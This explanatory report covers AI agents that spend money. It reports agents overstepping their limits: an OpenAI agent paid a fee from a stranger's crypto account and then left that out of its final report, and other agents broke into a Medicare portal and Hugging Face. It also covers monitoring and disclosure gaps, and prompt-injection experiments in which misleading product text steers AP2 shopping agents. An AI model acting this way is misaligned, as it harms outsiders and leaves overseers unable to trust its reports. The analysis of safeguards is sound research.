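In a similar case on 26 June 2026, a research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype cryptocurrency trading app during internal training. The job included installing small programs on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network whose tokens have no monetary value. Installing a program costs a fee in those tokens. OpenAI had given the agent no tokens and no permission to spend from any account it found, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. After trying to get free tokens, the agent found a poorly protected account belonging to someone else and paid the fee from it.

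The agent considered whether this was acceptable. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the agent's recorded reasoning: "But using public known key/funds ethically?" The agent concluded "Fine" after deciding that the tokens were worthless and effectively abandoned.

The agent then finished the job properly. It checked that the programs worked, updated the records and followed an instruction to restrict what the app's order button could do, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else's crypto wallet to deploy contracts*. But the agent's final report did not mention that it had spent a stranger's tokens. Every statement in a report like that can be true, so checking the statements would not expose the omission. A reviewer would have had to notice that the job required a fee and that the agent had no money, and then infer that somebody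 else had paid.

The payment could not have shown up in OpenAI's own accounts, because the tokens came from somebody else's. The tokens were worth nothing, so their owner was unlikely to complain or even notice. That left the log and the agent's recorded reasoning. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI discovered the incident only on 25 September, while reviewing the activity of older models. That was 91 days after the payment, although the evidence was clear enough, since the agent had written down its doubts and its excuse.

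The agent's excuse has some force, since it's hard to name anyone who lost money, but the same argument could justify spending an old gift card or a forgotten balance at a supplier. OpenAI objected that the agent had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of the account holder's permission. An agent in this position should stop and report that it can't pay. This agent made things worse by leaving the account out of its final report, where a sentence about it would have let a person reject the agent's reasoning the same day.

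OpenAI has since added safeguards to keep agents off the live internet in similar tasks. It says its monitoring now covers all traffic and alerts the security team if a model gets online. Blocking internet access would have prevented this payment, but a shopping agent needs the internet. An alert every time it went online would be useless. A better trigger for such an agent would be any attempt to use an account or password that its deployer did not supply.

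### Fifty-four days to notice and thirty to tell

Eight days before the wallet incident, another internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching spending on medicines. The portal belongs to the government agency Services Australia. The agent retrieved some files that were not public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

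| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers it | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 30 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 4 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the discovery date. The date fits emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, these show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained of an 84-day delay, which is the count from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days by Australian time.

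The two delays have different causes. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in because it was not checking this activity as it happened, and found it only during a retrospective review of what it described as billions of runs. Better monitoring could have shortened that delay, but not the next 30 days, because OpenAI already knew about the break-in by then.

OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A full investigation helps Services Australia learn whether anyone's medical records were involved, but the agency didn't need to know that to start fixing the portal. While OpenAI investigated, somebody else could have found the same weakness. A short message in August with the portal's address,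 the time and the method would have been enough to begin repairs.

OpenAI also sent the message to the wrong place, an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The government was responsible for some of the delay too, because the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear for nine days after the email. Still, it is reasonable to expect a company to phone someone when it learns that its agent has broken into a government system.

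*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September, sets out a procedure for disclosing such behaviour. Any employee can flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within 12, but complex cases have no fixed timetable. Complex cases include those that affect people outside the company, who most need a deadline. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these cases as soon as possible.

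### Why 44 cases do not give a rate

METR's collection of AI agent incidents, described in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, held 44 cases in May 2026. METR included an incident only if an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do and 24 from public documents. Two companies supplied the other two anonymously.

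METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An AI model then assigns finer scores within each level. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even if the user had looked more closely.

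These two scales do not record whether an agent spent money or affected an outsider, so METR's totals do not show what share of cases involved either. The inclusion rule also fits commerce poorly. The keyboard sale would probably not qualify, because Muse acted under a permission Robb had given. An agent that cheated a supplier exactly as its owner wished would not qualify either.

METR found no case in its collection of incidents where an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is encouraging, but incidents in which an agent did erase the evidence would be much less likely to be in the collection. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

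METR's list can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't include the total amount of work in which an incident could have happened. Its cases are also not a random sample. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference may only be because Anthropic publishes more detail, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often. METR selected the 18 cases from its own tests because they were interesting, after finding more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.

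Suppose two companies each run a million jobs. At the first, agents exceed their authority 100 times, and the company detects 50 of these cases and publishes 10. At the second, agents exceed their authority 20 times, and the company detects and publishes every case. The second company's agents exceed their authority a fifth as often, but its published count is twice as high. If customers or regulators treated the published counts as rates, they would penalise the second company for detecting and publishing a larger share of its cases.

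The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that starts from news articles instead, so its entries are broader than METR's but depend on what the press covers. AI writes the summaries and the explanations of why an event counts, and each entry carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. One entry, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), is about a research finding on what flawed training data can do to a model. The monitor included it because of the potential for harm. Andon Market has at least two entries, one for Luna's false statements and one for the dismissal.

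Unlike METR's scales, the OECD's monitor labels the type of harm and who suffered it. Its entry on the dismissal lists the harm as economic and the affected groups as workers and business. Someone could use these labels to find cases involving money, but would have to read the articles before counting the cases.

Press interest also depends little on how common a problem is. The AI Incident Database, another public collection, has five reports about a coding agent that destroyed a company's data and one about an OpenAI agent that made an unauthorised purchase of $31.43. Small unauthorised purchases may be much more common than destroyed databases, but few people would report one to a journalist.

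Outsiders can correct some of the bias in what companies report. In September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, searched the web for traces of stray agents and found a dormant German wiki where agents had been posting messages. Fortune (2026) reports that the group then identified more affected sites. OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said it had not considered the activity a security incident. Searches like these can find only the traces agents leave in public, so they miss payments and private emails.

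### Monitoring while the agent works

OpenAI has used another model to read complete records of agents' sessions, including their reasoning, and grade each one within 30 minutes of the session ending, according to AINews. That would be too late to stop a card payment, but often soon enough to cancel an order before the shop sends it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also have safety alerts sent to their own systems.

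Part of the cost of monitoring is computing. If a model could read each record for a tenth of a cent, a billion records would cost $1 million. False alarms may cost more. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them unauthorised, and the monitor catches 90% of unauthorised actions but also flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 11 alerts a day, and only about one in 12 would be real. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 55 minutes a day, which costs about $27 at $30 an hour. A small shop might not think that worth paying, and whoever checks the alerts will soon expect them to be false.

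When monitoring raises a genuine alert, someone has to act on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board during a test, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. In July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Monitoring also has to cover agents running inside the company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe, but these agents were running internally.

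### Matching payments to orders

Reconciliation means comparing the account statement with the orders and approvals, and asking about anything that doesn't match. Bookkeepers have long done this, and it requires no trust in the agent. It would quickly catch a purchase like the $31.43 one, because the payment would have no matching approval.

Comparing records with payments can also reveal missing payments. Vendo recorded supplies as bought when it had not ordered them, and a daily comparison would have shown purchases without payments well before the night it finally placed the orders. In the wallet incident, the agent's work had a known fee, but OpenAI had no matching expense. A missing expense should prompt someone to ask why, though few bookkeepers investigate bills that don't arrive.

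Software can do most of the matching cheaply. If five of a shop's 100 monthly payments don't match, a person who spends ten minutes on each will need less than an hour. The check comes after the money has gone, so a shop that reconciles its accounts monthly could repeat the same mistake for weeks. It also misses anything that doesn't go through the account, such as a rude email or a disclosed home address, and it catches an order on credit only when the bill arrives. The £1,426 catering order in Manchester could have gone unnoticed for a month under this check.

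Complaints can fill some of these gaps, but only if somebody reads them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to search users' replies for signs that an AI has done something wrong. A shop could do the same with messages from customers and suppliers. This would find problems nobody had thought to look for, but would miss harm to people who don't know they have been harmed, such as a supplier who matched a competing quote that the agent had invented.

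### A duty to give notice

Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the German wiki. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The code may not cover a break-in at an Australian portal, but a five-day limit on notifying the agency would have required OpenAI to send its email by 16 August. OpenAI sent it on 10 September.

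But the five days start when the company becomes aware of the breach. Such a deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare delay, and it could even lengthen similar delays, because a company can avoid having breaches to report by rarely checking its logs. Companies that must report breaches should therefore also be required to look for them. For example, deployers of agents that spend money could be required to reconcile every payment within a month.

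Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a company may have to correct them in public. They also take up the recipient's time. Services Australia spent several days checking the weakness that OpenAI described, and an agency that received a notice for every stray visit by an agent would soon read them as carelessly as people read approval prompts. It would make sense to require urgent notice when an agent has bypassed a security barrier, taken money or disclosed private information, and to let companies report lesser cases periodically. Under this rule the owner of the test wallet should get a notice, even though the tokens were worthless, because it would tell the owner that strangers can spend from the account.

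A notice also gives only the company's version of events. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave, The Decoder reports. An investigation would cost far more than an emailed notice and would make little sense for a minor error such as a wrong birthday present. It is easier to justify when the company whose agent caused the harm holds nearly all the evidence, as OpenAI did in the wallet and Medicare cases.

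## How payment systems limit and record what an agent spends

A card payment shows that someone used valid card details and that the bank approved the shop's charge, but not whether the cardholder wanted the goods. When a person orders from a shop's website and enters her card details herself, the shop can reasonably assume that she wants what she ordered. An agent that has misunderstood her can enter the same details, and the payment will look identical to the bank.

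Two new protocols, shared technical rules that any company can build into its software, are meant to improve on this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user sign limits that software checks before the agent can pay. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, gives the shop a payment token that works for only one purchase.

Suppose Nadia asks her agent for "running shoes, under $120, this week". The agent can see from her past orders that she takes a women's size 8.

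### Signed limits under Google's protocol

AP2 launched in September 2025 with three signed records, covering the user's intent, the basket and the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two, a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for what it may pay. Each is "open" while it only sets limits and "closed" once it applies to a particular basket.

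Nadia doesn't want to wait at her screen, so the purchase would go like this:

1. Her agent drafts the two open mandates. The checkout mandate can list acceptable shops and products. The payment mandate can set a maximum amount, a range of payment dates and the card to use.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software with no language model involved, shows Nadia the drafts. She confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates.
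3. Nadia leaves. The agent finds a pair of shoes, and the shop sends back a signed description of the basket.
4. The agent prepares closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key.
5. The company that holds Nadia's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates against her limits and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandates against her limits and the basket. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket and takes the money.
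7. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

A digital signature is a code computed from a text with a secret key, and changing the text afterwards makes the signature invalid. Both closed mandates also contain a fingerprint of the shop's basket, so nobody can use Nadia's approval of one basket to pay for another. The checks in steps 5 and 6 must run in ordinary software. A customer could talk Claudius's manager into an exception, but a story about a special discount can't change the result when software checks whether $130 is more than $120.

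If Nadia stays at her screen, she sees the final basket and approves it directly. A shop can also ask her to return if it can't tell whether a basket meets one of her limits.

### A payment token for one basket

The Agentic Commerce Protocol has separate parts for checkout and payment. Nadia's agent first opens a checkout session with the shop, then chooses the shoes and a delivery option. Once she approves the purchase, the software running the agent sends her card details to the shop's payment provider, with an allowance that restricts their use. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* gives an example allowance that specifies a maximum amount, a currency, a shop, a checkout session and an expiry time. The request that sends the card details must also include at least one fraud signal, such as a score for the risk that someone is testing stolen card numbers.

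The provider replies with a token, which the agent's software passes to the shop at checkout. The shop then charges the token much as it would charge a card. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* makes the token single-use and leaves refunds and chargebacks to the shop and its payment provider.

Eco, a vendor that explains Stripe's version, writes that the agent never gets the card number. But other software still has to handle a number. Adyen, a payment company that supports ACP, requires the request to contain either the shopper's card number or a substitute issued by the card network. Nadia therefore depends on the AI company to keep that number away from the model.

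A thief who copied the token could not spend it at another shop, charge more than the maximum or use it next month. But the allowance has no field for what Nadia asked for. It refers to a checkout session, and if that session contains the wrong shoes, the payment will still go through.

### Three wrong purchases

The table shows how these limits would treat three mistakes if nobody looked at the basket. In the last column, the agent's software has set the token's maximum to Nadia's $120.

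| Purchase | AP2 with price and date limits | AP2 with a list of accepted products as well | ACP token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115 pair in the wrong size | Passes | Blocked, if the list is correct | Passes |
| $130 pair | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| $115 gift card | Passes | Blocked | Passes |

The $130 pair is the easiest purchase to stop. But under ACP, the software might base the token's maximum on the basket's total instead of Nadia's request. The maximum would then be $130, and the payment would go through. This would keep the shop from charging more than it quoted, but it wouldn't enforce her budget.

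AP2 has no standard limit for shoe size. A checkout mandate can list products by code, and shops often use a separate code for each size, so a correct list would block the wrong size. But the agent writes the list, and if it enters size 9 by mistake, the software will accept that size and reject the one Nadia wanted. She could notice the mistake before she signs if the screen shows her the size. In a sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the size appears in the product code but not in the product's title, so a screen showing only titles would hide it.

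A list of products would also block the gift card, which satisfies the price limit, the date and probably the list of shops. But the agent must know before Nadia leaves which shoes are acceptable. If a suitable pair that isn't on the list goes on sale on Thursday, the agent can't buy it without asking her.

AP2's standard limits can restrict the date of payment but not the date of delivery, so if Nadia asks for shoes "this week", her agent could pay on Friday for a pair that arrives a fortnight later. The standard limits don't cover return terms either, so the agent could also buy a pair that can't be returned. Companies can define new kinds of limit, but software that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed. This rule is safe, but it means that if Nadia insisted on returnable shoes, her agent could buy only from shops whose software recognised the new limit.

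The limits can also reject a purchase that Nadia would have wanted. A $115 pair with $6 delivery comes to $121, which the software would reject for exceeding her $120 maximum, though she might be willing to pay the extra dollar.

The $120 limit applies to each payment, not to the agent's total spending. If the agent bought two $115 pairs separately, both payments would pass and Nadia would pay $230. AP2 forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for a second purchase unless the first has been rejected. It allows the payment companies to refuse a second purchase but doesn't require them to. For repeated purchases, AP2 has a separate limit on total spending.

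The documentation is also inconsistent about the unit of money. It requires the maximum in cents, so Nadia's limit would be written as 12000, but the example beside that rule gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If one company's software wrote 12000 and another's read it as dollars, Nadia's limit for the shoes would be $12,000 instead of $120.

### How a product description can change the purchase

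AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the signed limits to contain the damage. The limits stop attacks that need to exceed them, but attackers can often succeed while staying within them.

Suppose a shop sells one suitable pair of shoes for $80 and another for $115. The description of the more expensive pair includes a false claim that makes the cheaper one look like a bad choice. Nadia's agent relies on this claim and picks the $115 pair. The shop signs an accurate description of the basket, the agent signs the closed mandates, and every check passes because the shoes are the right size and cost less than $120. Nadia pays $35 more than she needed to. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would not catch this, because the shop made a false claim about its goods and gave the agent no commands.

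In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and colleagues (2026) made the same point about an earlier version of AP2, that signed records protect a transaction but not the reasoning that led to it. Their small test consisted of ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes. In a much larger test in September 2026, described in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran AP2's published sample agents with fictional users and planted misleading text in product descriptions.

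With the inexpensive Google models that the sample agents use or are moving to, the text led the agent to look up another customer's saved payment methods in 90% of 50 trials and corrupted the basket in 56% of another 50. A false factual claim led the agent to choose a more expensive product in 73% of 90 trials.

These rates are for a persistent attacker. The researchers improved the wording over three rounds, and the first round succeeded only 32% of the time for the payment lookup and 14% for the basket. The test couldn't show how often real shops do anything like this.

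The false claims succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time across 17 Google models, 41% of the time with GPT-5.5 and about 1% of the time with Claude Opus 5, which tended to question the claim or check with the shop. More expensive Google models were not reliably safer, so shoppers can't use price as a guide when comparing agents. Few shoppers could run such a test themselves.

How the text reached the assistant also mattered. When the researchers pasted their most effective claim into Google's consumer assistant, it rejected the claim in all eight trials. When it read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve. The trials were few and the assistant only made a recommendation, but an agent that shops online will get most of its product information from web pages.

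Louck and colleagues also applied two of AP2's limits to successful attacks collected across 27 models. The table shows how many of these attacks each type of limit would have stopped.

| What the text made the agent do | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the wrong seller | 634 | A list of approved payees blocked all of them |
| Accept a higher price than the shop displayed | 534 | A ceiling at the displayed price blocked all of them |
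| Add an unwanted item without raising the total | 597 | The ceiling blocked none |
| Choose a dearer product | 567 | A tight ceiling blocked all of them, but a generous budget did not |

The limits work well if someone fills them in. One of AP2's two sample shopping agents does this, but the other, for users who approve the basket themselves, leaves them empty, so a developer who started from it would have to add them.

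The researchers propose saving a copy of the listing when the agent reads it and comparing the final basket with that copy. This would catch the unwanted item, because the shop never displayed it as part of the offer. It can't catch a more expensive product that the shop displayed at its real price. The comparison rejected none of the 68 baskets corrupted in this way.

For those baskets, they suggest asking the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68. It also required confirmation for 16 of 24 legitimate purchases. In all 16, the user had reason to want the more expensive product but had set no budget. When users stated a budget, the rule let the agent spend up to that amount without asking.

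Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without reducing protection. That seems too optimistic. Nadia stated a budget of $120, so the rule would accept the $115 pair without telling her about the $80 one. She can afford the more expensive pair, but she may still want to save $35. The agent's software could instead show her the price difference and let her choose how large a difference must be for it to alert her.

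Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined the rest of the system. They catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. One weakness is that Nadia might approve a marketplace as her seller while an unnamed company behind it supplies the shoes and handles any dispute. A list of approved sellers protects her less if one entry covers thousands of businesses.

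### What card networks check, and what they can prove later

When a card network takes part in an AP2 purchase, it must check the payment mandate before it helps release a payment credential. The shop or its payment company can mark the transaction as coming from an agent. The bank that issued Nadia's card can ask her for more proof of identity.

The companies also need a reason to trust the signature on Nadia's mandates, and AP2 supports two arrangements for this. In the first, Nadia has a digital credential from an issuer that shops and payment companies trust, and she can use it with many different agents. In the second, the shops and payment companies trust the agent's provider, so each of them has to keep a list of approved providers. The second arrangement is simpler but gives more power to the provider, which holds the signing key. AP2 requires the provider to keep that key inaccessible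 to the agent, because an agent that could sign for Nadia could also set its own limits.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system produces proof of what a user authorised. According to Louck and colleagues, it helps settle disputes after a purchase but does not prevent bad purchases.

AP2's mandates and receipts provide similar evidence. Someone investigating a complaint can recompute the fingerprints to confirm that the limits, basket, payment and receipts belong together. If the shop charged $130 under a $120 limit, the records would show it. They would usefully add to the audit trail because the agent could not change them without being detected.

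If Nadia disputed the $115 pair in the wrong size, the same records might count against her, because they would show that she signed a $120 limit and that the purchase met it. AP2's standard fields cover products, shops and amounts, but not her original sentence or the descriptions her agent read. She would need both to prove that the agent misunderstood her or that the shop misled it. An agent's developer could save them with the mandates at little cost. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the records or how a customer can obtain them.

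### How much of this is in use

PYMNTS reports that Google announced more than 60 supporters when it launched AP2, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Their support shows interest in a common standard, but it doesn't mean their customers can use AP2 to buy anything. Nearly a year later, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to examine and had to build their own.

AP2's sample agents use mock payment services, and its documentation still describes purchases that people fully delegate to agents as coming "in the near future". Work on the standard has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless sign-in standards. The move may reassure companies that were reluctant to depend on a protocol controlled by Google.

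Several payment companies offer ACP tokens, some with restrictions. In February 2026 Worldpay limited its version to guest card payments and did not support 3DS, banks' extra identity check for online purchases. Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* still described its service as a beta in May. These services show that a shop could accept such payments, but not how many shoppers make them. A count of completed purchases would be more informative, especially alongside counts of purchases that the limits blocked and that customers disputed.

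### Payments that nobody can reverse

If Nadia pays by card for the wrong shoes, she can request a chargeback. A cryptocurrency transfer has no card network to handle such a request, so once it goes through, she generally needs the recipient to send the money back.

Coinbase's x402 is a protocol for paying in cryptocurrency. It can work with AP2, whose documentation demonstrates an agent paying through x402 while its user is away. The user can therefore sign the same kinds of limits as for a card payment. These limits matter more with cryptocurrency, because a mistaken payment is much harder to correct than one made by card.

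In February 2026 an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger on X its entire holding of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke. The stranger had asked for a small amount to help pay for his uncle's medical treatment. Relaying other outlets' reports, *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) puts the transfer at 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, worth roughly $250,000 at the time. *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) gives a much higher value, probably because the price rose afterwards. The recipient may not have been able to get either sum, since selling 52 million tokens of a small currency would tend to lower its price.

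No published evidence seems to establish the cause. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, repeats an X user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a number and sent 52.439 million. The Bitcoin Street Journal instead reports that a crash erased the agent's knowledge of its existing balance, so it mistook all its tokens for a recent purchase.

A limit in the wallet software would have helped in either case. At the value Sikder gives, the intended gift was worth about $250, so a cap of $500 per transfer would have allowed it and blocked the transfer that was actually sent. The software would have had to convert the tokens to dollars at the current price, because a limit set in tokens allows a larger dollar amount as the price rises.

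Within hours the agent was giving away more tokens, some worth $500, to people who sent it evidence of doing things like throwing a stone into a river. A cap on each transfer would have allowed those gifts too, so the wallet would also have needed a daily limit.

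## Who bears the loss when an agent gets it wrong

Payment limits can stop a mistaken purchase only before the money leaves. After that, somebody has to absorb the loss.

Suppose Nadia asks her agent to buy a dining table for up to $400. The agent misreads a price and orders a $600 table marked "final sale", and the shop delivers what the agent ordered. Nadia gets her money back only if the sale doesn't bind her, or if the shop, her bank or the agent's provider has to refund her.

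### Whether the sale binds Nadia

If a human assistant had ordered the table, a court would look at what authority she had. Actual authority covers whatever the principal told the agent to do or clearly implied. In another Mondaq article's examples, an instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each gives express authority, while an instruction to place the regular grocery order every Sunday implies some discretion. Nadia's assistant would have had no actual authority to spend $600.

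The assistant could still bind Nadia through apparent authority. Under this rule, an agent who reasonably seems authorised can bind the principal even after exceeding instructions, as long as the principal did something to create that impression. Nadia gave the assistant her card, and the shop couldn't see the $400 limit. Similarly, the caterer in Manchester had no obvious way to know that the agent's order needed approval.

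However, an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. According to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, only a person can be an agent, and computer programs are instruments of the people who use them. This tends to help the shop, since people are normally responsible for what their tools do.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, also favours the shop. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. A similar federal rule, which also applies in New York, requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Nadia therefore can't escape the sale just because no human agreed to it, but she could argue that an order she had forbidden isn't attributable to her. The model law was written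 in 1999 with programs that followed preset rules in mind, and its comments left courts room to treat more autonomous ones differently.

Section 10 of the same act deals with errors, but it fits Nadia's case poorly. If Nadia herself types 10 instead of 1 on a shop's automated site, she can cancel the order, provided the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. But the rule covers an error "made by the individual", and Nadia's agent made this one. The agent also probably clicked through a confirmation page, which would have been a chance to correct the error.

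Companies have not avoided liability by blaming their software. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. A page linked from the answer said the airline gave no such refunds, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that Air Canada had negligently misled Moffatt and ordered it to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

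The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it, and it concerned a false statement rather than a purchase. It would still worry a shop whose agent wrongly told customers they could return a table. If only Nadia's own agent read that statement, she would also have to persuade a court that she had relied on it.

Contract law gives some relief to a party that makes a mistake if the other side knows about it. The customer who bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 from one of Andon Labs' vending agents could hardly have thought the price was intended, so a court might well have let the shop cancel the sale. If an agent mistakenly buys a $600 table for $600, the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the buyer probably couldn't cancel on this ground.

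It is harder to say whose knowledge counts when software acts on both sides. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after automated trades exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and let the trades stand. That program followed fixed rules, but a language model chooses its words and offers as it goes, so its developer may know nothing about a particular sale.

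Courts had not yet applied agency law to autonomous AI systems when Mondaq published its article, soon after Google announced AP2 in 2025. The arguments above therefore rest on older cases and on statutes written for simpler software.

### Recovering $600 from a bank or card company

If the sale binds Nadia, her chance of a refund depends on how her agent paid. The table applies if Nadia gave the agent her payment details and had not withdrawn its access.

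| Payment | Does it count as authorised? | What dispute remains? | Who probably bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Yes | A claim against the shop, or under the card network's rules | Nadia |
| Credit card | Probably, through apparent authority | A claim that she did not accept the goods, or that they did not arrive as agreed | The shop if her claim succeeds, otherwise Nadia |
| Wire transfer | Probably, and it may bind her even if not | Very little against the bank | Nadia |

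The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers from unauthorised debit card transfers. Under section 1005.2(m), this protection doesn't cover transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or code to, unless she had told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if a relative or colleague exceeds the authority she gave them. An AI agent isn't a "person" under the regulation, but this doesn't help Nadia, because if the agent is only her tool, she made the transfer herself.

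The exception gives her a reason to notify the bank as well as change the agent's settings. Once the bank has her notice and has had time to act on it, any further payment by the agent should count as unauthorised. She can also limit the loss in advance by giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance, as advice reported by Kiplinger suggests. With $400 in that account, the $600 payment would fail unless the bank allowed an overdraft.

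Under the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, which govern credit cards, a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Nadia would probably fail to show that the charge was unauthorised, for the same reasons that the sale probably binds her.

Section 1026.13 gives Nadia another argument. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that she or her "designee" did not accept, or that did not arrive as agreed. She has to write to the card company within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. Nadia can argue that she never accepted the table if she refuses the delivery, but probably not if she uses it for a month. The rule does not cover complaints about the quality of accepted goods. The shop would reply that it delivered what it had agreed to deliver, and that the agent, as her designee,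 had accepted the terms.

Mondaq points out that a customer who merely dislikes what an agent chose has an incentive to report a failed delivery. A shop with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its card processor, so it may refund the customer even when it could win the dispute.

Wire transfers are the hardest to recover. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. Under section 4A-202, if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if she never authorised it. Section 4A-203 makes an exception for some outside fraud, but not for an order caused by someone the customer entrusted with her payments.

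These procedures check who sent an order but don't check whether it makes sense. Under Citi's online agreement (2026), they are not meant to detect errors in a customer's instructions, and a transfer may be final even if the account number doesn't match the named recipient. Citi may ask for a code, a call or a fingerprint before it sends a wire, which could involve Nadia in the transaction again. But the bank has done what it promised even if she confirms the request without reading the amount.

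### What the banks' new terms change

Several US banks rewrote their terms in late 2026, after Meta released Muse. In a new section, Citi cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer uses one, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised, including acts that conflict with the customer's instructions. Citi will also treat activity as authorised if the login details leak from the agent to somebody else. The customer must monitor the agent, and Citi accepts no duty to investigate the agent's authority.

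Citi defines an AI agent as software that acts for a customer, even if its action is "non-autonomous". Read literally, this definition could include a password manager. The section doesn't apply to Citi's own AI tools.

Under Wells Fargo's similar terms, effective 24 November, requests from an outside agent "may be treated as if they came directly from you", according to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). The new section describes the use of agents as "at your own risk" and disclaims any duty to monitor them, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan Chase's revised agreement also treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own. National Law Review gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, but More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*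 gives 27 October 2026. More also quotes the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, telling analysts, "There's a liability transfer."

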